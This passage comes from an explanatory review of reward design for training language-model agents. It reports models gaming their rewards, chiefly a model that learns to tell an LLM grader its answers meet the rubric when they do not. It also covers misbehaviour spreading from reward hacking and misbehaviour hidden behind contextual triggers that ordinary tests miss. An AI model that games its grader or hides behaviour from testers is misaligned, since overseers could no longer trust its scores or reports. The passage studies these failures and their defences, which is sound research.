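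| B | 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.250 | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.020 | 0.270 |

Training would favor A, which succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a progress weight of λ, a less successful policy can have the higher expected reward only if the gap in success rates is less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 20 percentage points for λ = 0.25. This limit is loose for hard tasks, where success rates are often below 20%. A smaller λ would tighten it but would not reduce the influence of Φ in a group where every attempt fails, because the rescaling in GRPO cancels λ there.

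In those groups the agent learns only from the progress score, so the score must be hard to game. Hu and colleagues admitted a task only if 14 attempts to game it all scored zero, though other exploits might still work. They also report the share of tasks fully solved separately from the average partial score, so a model that only collected partial credit would not have raised the share fully solved.

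The test of the progress reward used a model with 9 billion parameters and 18 computing and mathematics tasks that the model had not trained on. With five attempts at each task, the model trained with the progress reward fully solved two tasks (11%), compared with one (6%) for the model rewarded only for passing. The average partial score, which varies less by chance, rose from 0.25 to 0.29. A simpler version, which rewarded the level of Φ at every turn instead of the change in Φ, gave the model the same incentive to delay as the car that waited at the line for its bonus. This version reached the same partial score but fully solved only one task. Its attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of room before submitting.

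### Persuading the grader

In the faults described so far, as in the control tasks, a reward term has the wrong weight, leaves something out or rewards the same achievement repeatedly. Using a language model as the grader introduces another fault, because the grader reads the agent's answer, which can include claims about its own quality. Unlike a car, which can't change its measured distance to a wall by claiming to be farther away, a chatbot may convince the grader that its answer is complete by saying so.

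In *OPD Before RL*, one model claimed more and more often during training that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The researchers searched the answers for phrases that claimed correctness, then had another model regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. For each criterion about content, the second grader had to quote the lines that satisfied it, and a program checked the quotations. The phrase search can miss claims in unfamiliar wording, but requiring quotations also helps against answers that omit the derivation without claiming to be correct.

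The experiments with planted bonuses show how much damage this can do. On medical questions, ordinary training raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A second language model used as a judge may not detect the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that its habits happened to match the judge's preferences. This is a reason to choose graders from different companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, although they do not rule out errors that all their judges share.

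Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step. This should make it harder for the model to exploit the wording of a single criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts, but neither method makes the grader itself harder to persuade.

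### Whether gaming spreads

A model that learns to game its reward on one kind of task might also start to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports the effect in the training of commercial models, not only in artificial tests. *School of Reward Hacks* makes a similar claim about models that learn to game harmless tasks.

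If this is right, a faulty reward term also does harm outside the task it belongs to. By contrast, the car that waited for its bonus wasted time at one junction, and nothing in that example would make it drive worse on a motorway.

One proposed mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks the model for the unwanted behaviour. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave when asked rather than as a general habit, so that it behaves better once the request is removed. Two papers on the method report such an improvement.

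*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the bad behaviour behind contextual triggers, which are features of a prompt that bring it back. A model could then pass every test written in ordinary language and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Testers would therefore need to include prompts that look like the training tasks, with and without the request to misbehave.
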